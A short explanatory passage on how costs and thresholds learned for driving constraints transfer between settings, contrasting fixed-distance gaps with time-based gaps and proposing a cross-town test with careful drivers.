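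Whether a cost transfers depends a lot on its features. A minimum gap of 30 metres learned in a city is far too short on a motorway, whereas a minimum gap of two seconds adjusts to the speed. Costs based on the position of a particular junction won't transfer at all.

Thresholds are harder to transfer than costs because a rate learned on quiet roads may be impossible to meet on busy ones, as with a reference agent's braking. A designer could check for this by learning the constraints in one town and testing whether careful drivers in another meet them. If many of those drivers fail, the constraints describe the first town's traffic as much as they describe good driving.
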